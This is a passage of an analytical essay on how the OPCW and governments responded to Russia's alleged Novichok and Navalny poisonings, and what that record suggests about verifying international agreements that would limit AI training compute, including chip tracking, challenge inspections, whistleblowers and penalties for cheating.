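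This time the accusers took the next step under Article IX by sending their questions through the Executive Council, as Chad, Mauritania and Benin had done with Sudan the year before. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that the five submitted their request on 5 March and that the chairperson forwarded it to Russia the same day. The Council circulated Russia's response on 13 March and decided to "remain seized of the matter", meaning that it kept the case open. In the debate, Germany (2026) said the death showed that Russia had "a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme" besides Novichok. That goes further than the published evidence, because one poisoning would show that Russia had some of the toxin and was willing to use it, but not how much work lay behind it.

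France sent the Council a further note on 4 May, which the OPCW passed to members in *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The note came exactly 60 days after the request, on the first day the five could ask for a special session. No special session or challenge inspection appears to have followed.

### Sanctions and the lost Council seat

With the treaty's procedures stalled, governments mostly punished Russia on their own. In October 2020 the EU froze the assets of six Russians and one organisation over the Navalny poisoning and banned the six from travelling to the EU. Britain applied the same measures. On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on Russian scientists and laboratories that it linked to the development, production and study of Novichok and epibatidine, as reported in Euronews' *Лондон вводит новые санкции против причастных к разработке "Новичка"* (2026). These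 sanctions were a more direct response to the weapons work than expelling diplomats, because they targeted the people and institutions that Britain believes carry it out.

The penalties do not seem to have changed much. If the five governments are right, Russia killed Navalny with another poison less than four years after the 2020 sanctions. Milton Leitenberg, who has spent decades tracking false claims about biological weapons, told the trade magazine CBRNe World that Russia "does not care about the CWC" and wants to tear it down. He also thinks these poisonings are meant only to kill, not to send a message (CBRNe World's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026)). His view of the motive differs from Hughes's on Salisbury, and the motive affects what penalties could achieve. A state that wants the world to notice may accept exposure, whereas one that wants a quiet death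 has a reason to look for poisons that laboratories are less likely to find. But Leitenberg's claim about Russia's attitude to the CWC is too sweeping, because Russia has stayed in the treaty, negotiated over the Schedules, nominally answered formal questions and campaigned every year to get back onto the Council.

That campaign has gone badly. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat when Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the places for Eastern Europe. The Russian foreign ministry blamed Western "financial and economic blackmail", according to China Daily. Russia lost again in 2024, to North Macedonia and Czechia, and in 2025, when Ukraine won 99 votes, Slovakia 107 and Slovenia 122, according to Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The Russian tabloid Life.ru's *Исполнительный совет ОЗХО вновь сформировали без участия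 России* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46. The Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) confirms Russia's total and its fourth defeat in a row. By Life.ru's count, Russia had 65 votes in 2023, one short of the number it needed, and 51 in 2025.

The Novichok cases alone do not explain Russia's defeats in Council elections. Council terms last two years, so Russia must have won its last term after the 2020 poisoning. The defeats began only after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where several governments also accuse it of using chemicals on the battlefield. Britain and Ukraine cited Russia's treaty violations when they opposed its candidacy in 2025, but nobody can tell how much those violations, as opposed to the war, influenced the other votes.

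Without a seat, Russia could no longer vote on the Council, but it could still speak there. In March 2026 it took part in the debate on Navalny as an observer, exercised its right of reply and had its notes circulated to the members. After the latest defeat, Tarabrin complained that a bloc with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, according to Telyashev (2026) in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*.

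The OPCW's more immediate problem that week was a shortage of money. Life.ru reports that on 23 November the organisation's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced plans to suspend some operations from 1 December because members owed it 20 million euros, almost a quarter of its annual budget.

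## What the case is taken to show about verifying AI agreements

Most proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model and enforce the limit by tracking specialised chips. Such an agreement would have to bind the United States and China, much as the CWC had to bind Russia. A sceptic can use the Novichok case against it as follows.

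1. The CWC has professional inspectors, and members can send them to any site in another member state.
2. Russia kept nerve agents that it had never declared anyway.
3. The world found out only because somebody used one.
4. The penalties after Salisbury did not prevent a second Novichok poisoning two years later.
5. AI is easier to hide than a nerve agent.
6. A major power would therefore cheat on an AI treaty too.

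Hardly anyone has made this argument in print. The clearest version is an anonymous internet forum comment from about October 2025, which cited the Novichok poisonings alongside violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The commenter thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, probably requires only some researchers and fairly ordinary computers. Someone replied that it requires many expensive, specialised machines. No named specialist appears to have developed the argument further.

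Much of this account fits the record. The inspectors do exist, and AMC Insights (2026), published at Sweden's Uppsala University, puts their number at about 100. But the claim that only use revealed the Novichoks is too strong. Vil Mirzayanov had described the programme in the 1990s, and Western governments apparently knew of it by then. The Salisbury attack added samples that outside laboratories could test. The inspectors never searched a suspected Novichok site, because no member ever sent them to one. The case is therefore poor evidence on how well such inspections work, though it is better evidence on whether governments will ask for them.

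### What AI treaty proposals take from the CWC

People who draft AI treaties mostly find the CWC encouraging, and they have few other precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements: the CWC and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has collapsed.

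*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements, including the OPCW. It cites Syria and Ukraine as examples of chemical violations but omits Salisbury and Navalny. It also lists the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the powers that "played crucial roles" in making agreements effective. The OPCW has never conducted a challenge inspection, so any effect must have come from deterrence, and the authority did not deter Russia from keeping Novichoks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests challenge inspections of data centres "similar to those conducted by" the OPCW, wording that wrongly implies the OPCW has conducted some.

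*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, makes the more sweeping claim that the CWC's system makes it "difficult for states to maintain covert chemical weapons programs without detection". Lord Hughes was sure that Russia had Novichoks in both 1997 and 2018, so on his findings Russia kept a covert programme undetected for 21 years. The claim is probably right about a programme big enough to supply an army. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the CWC has trouble enforcing its rules against powerful states, which seems the more useful lesson for AI.

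*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Countries would also have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor how the chips are used.

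Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the CWC's but seem to reverse the voting rule. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote. In the AI draft, challenge inspections need approval from a council that at first consists of the United States and China, and the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. On its face, this lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have their own intelligence agencies, and their inspectors could be present at declared sites, but neither would give them access to undeclared sites.

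The same imbalance appears across the field. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, six of which included challenge inspections. Overall, the proposals focused more on checking that known facilities comply than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Up to 2017, the OPCW's work in Russia was similarly limited to what Russia chose to show.

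### How hard AI is to hide

| | Novichoks | Large-scale AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the hidden thing | A small laboratory and a perfume bottle | Thousands of chips, drawing about 10 megawatts per 10,000 |
| Lists and thresholds | Lists that left out Novichoks until 2020, backed by a ban on any chemical held as a weapon | A compute threshold that weakens as training methods improve, backed by research limits in some proposals |
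| Inspection of undeclared sites | Available since 1997, never used | In six of eight proposals, untried |
| Intelligence from outside the treaty | A whistleblower spoke out, while governments that knew kept quiet | Satellites in six of eight proposals, whistleblower protections in five |
| Penalties on a major power | Expulsions and sanctions did not prevent further poisonings | Sanctions, a chip cut-off, a return to racing, or force |

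Size is the biggest difference, and for now it favours an AI treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could still find most facilities with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, mainly by satellite, if nobody was trying to hide them. Below that size, facilities quickly become much harder to detect, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

The 10,000-chip figure is rough because it depends on a single study of satellite images, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a state that was actively hiding them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect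 that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Hiding 10,000 chips is a major industrial undertaking, so the sceptic is wrong that AI is easier to hide than a nerve agent, at least at this scale. But judging a treaty requires comparing the difficulty of hiding those chips with what they could do before anyone found them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 10,000 H100s, about the smallest cluster that satellites can find, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day. In under a week, they could perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues consider near-frontier for 2025.

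Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years, well below the number that satellites can reliably detect. Two of the eight proposals would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, although both would require a licence for runs of 10²⁵ or more.

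The CWC's members were slow to update its lists, which is a warning for AI agreements that rely on computing thresholds. They took 27 months after Salisbury to bring two families of Novichoks under routine inspection. If the computing needed for a given model fell to a third each year, it would fall to about a twelfth in that time. To allow for this, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer.

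A compute threshold also has a weakness that the Schedules did not. The general-purpose criterion made a nerve agent illegal even if it was unlisted, but under a compute limit alone, a training run that stays below the limit is legal whatever it produces. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that more efficient training could let a developer obey the rule and still build what it was meant to prevent.

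Negotiators could write a broader ban on dangerous AI, but inspectors would have trouble applying it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on research that would make training more efficient. They reason that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so they would check the limits through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips.

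### Finding out in time

In the best-known cases of secret weapons work, the first public warning came from someone other than the inspectors. Mirzayanov disclosed the Novichok programme. Wasil and colleagues describe two other cases. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed a Soviet biological weapons programme that had employed more than 50,000 people. Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect the Soviet biological programme on a treaty with no real verification, but the CWC's verification system also missed the Novichoks.

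Baker and colleagues take this lesson more seriously than most. Three of their six main layers of verification are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and they treat inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement because somebody must first work out where to look. Developing frontier AI also involves more people who might talk than running a small poison laboratory does. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They warn that the numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work, and that a state could restrict a secret project to a few trusted people.

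A government that learns of a violation may also keep quiet to protect its sources, as Western governments seem to have done over the Novichoks. An agency that located a secret data centre would have the same reason to keep quiet, and the CWC's procedures never solved this problem.

The case is also taken to show that detection and response must be fast. In the second Navalny case, the CWC's 60-day wait for a special session ran out without any visible result. The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips would have passed the draft treaty's limit within about a day. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a rapid challenge procedure and consequences that the parties agree on in advance.

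Some of the technology for verifying AI agreements doesn't exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal tools are not feasible, but argue that physical access to data centres can often replace them. This is reassuring about declared sites, but inspectors can't get physical access to a site that nobody has found.

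### Punishing a major power

Other countries would have more leverage over a country that cheated on an AI agreement than they had over Russia. The Soviet Union developed the Novichoks itself, whereas advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A coalition could cut a violator off from new chips, though the ones it already had would keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building chips that authorities can disable remotely. Nothing similar is possible with a nerve agent, but the method would work only on chips with the feature built in.

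Baker and colleagues list several possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. They also include reciprocal non-compliance, in which the other parties also stop obeying the agreement. That threat was hardly available after Salisbury, because Britain was not going to start making nerve agents. By contrast, a government that caught its rival training a forbidden model might well restart its own programme. That prospect could deter cheating more than expelling diplomats does. But carrying out the threat would wreck the agreement and bring back the race that the agreement was supposed to stop.

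None of this guarantees that governments would act. Wasil and colleagues note that relying on the UN Security Council can end in deadlock, as it did over Syria. The CWC's members can impose some penalties themselves, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights. They do not appear to have done the same to Russia over the Novichok poisonings. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how states respond to violations, which is a large omission given that there was ample suspicion of Russia in the Novichok case.

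### How much cheating an agreement can survive

A treaty could be worth having even if sceptics are right that a major power would cheat. Russia destroyed almost 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons under the CWC while keeping a secret capacity that, as far as the Novichok cases show, it used for assassinations. For negotiators who mainly feared chemical warfare between armies, that is a decent result, though accusations that Russia has used chemicals in Ukraine make it look less good than it did in 2017.

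Daley argues that the acceptable amount of undetected cheating is always a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither side derived its number from seismology. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. The CWC's negotiators made a similar choice, less publicly, when they exempted the smallest plants from declaration.

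Some of the AI proposals would still be useful despite a fair amount of cheating. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations at a fixed level of computing power forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. In Daley's own example, which is less demanding still, the United States and China would declare their large training runs and allow monitoring, but both could go on developing AI. A small secret project would weaken either arrangement without making it pointless.

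The rejoinder is that even one violation could be catastrophic if it led to superintelligence. A Novichok poisoning is a terrible crime, but it has only a handful of victims. Scher and colleagues believe that building superintelligence prematurely, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If so, a treaty that stopped nine out of ten secret projects could still fail completely. They list covert projects by member states among the ways the agreement might collapse. They also foresee that leaders could weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Fear of cheating could then destroy the agreement even if nobody was cheating, and the Novichok case offers no real parallel for that.

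This rejoinder is strong if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, but in that case governments also have less motive to cheat. A secret stock of nerve agent is useful to the state that holds it, whereas a government that secretly built an AI it could not control would be among the victims. Daley considers the opposite possibility, that a lead in frontier AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this would have a far stronger reason to cheat than Russia had to keep Novichoks. The value of an imperfect treaty therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about controlling superintelligence, and better inspections would not change those beliefs.

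Negotiators also cannot simply demand that inspectors catch every violation, because a stricter standard requires more intrusive access. The more inspectors see of a data centre, the more they learn about its owner's commercial and military secrets. Daley expects governments to respond by restricting access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and gives opponents of the treaty grounds to ask again for a stricter standard.
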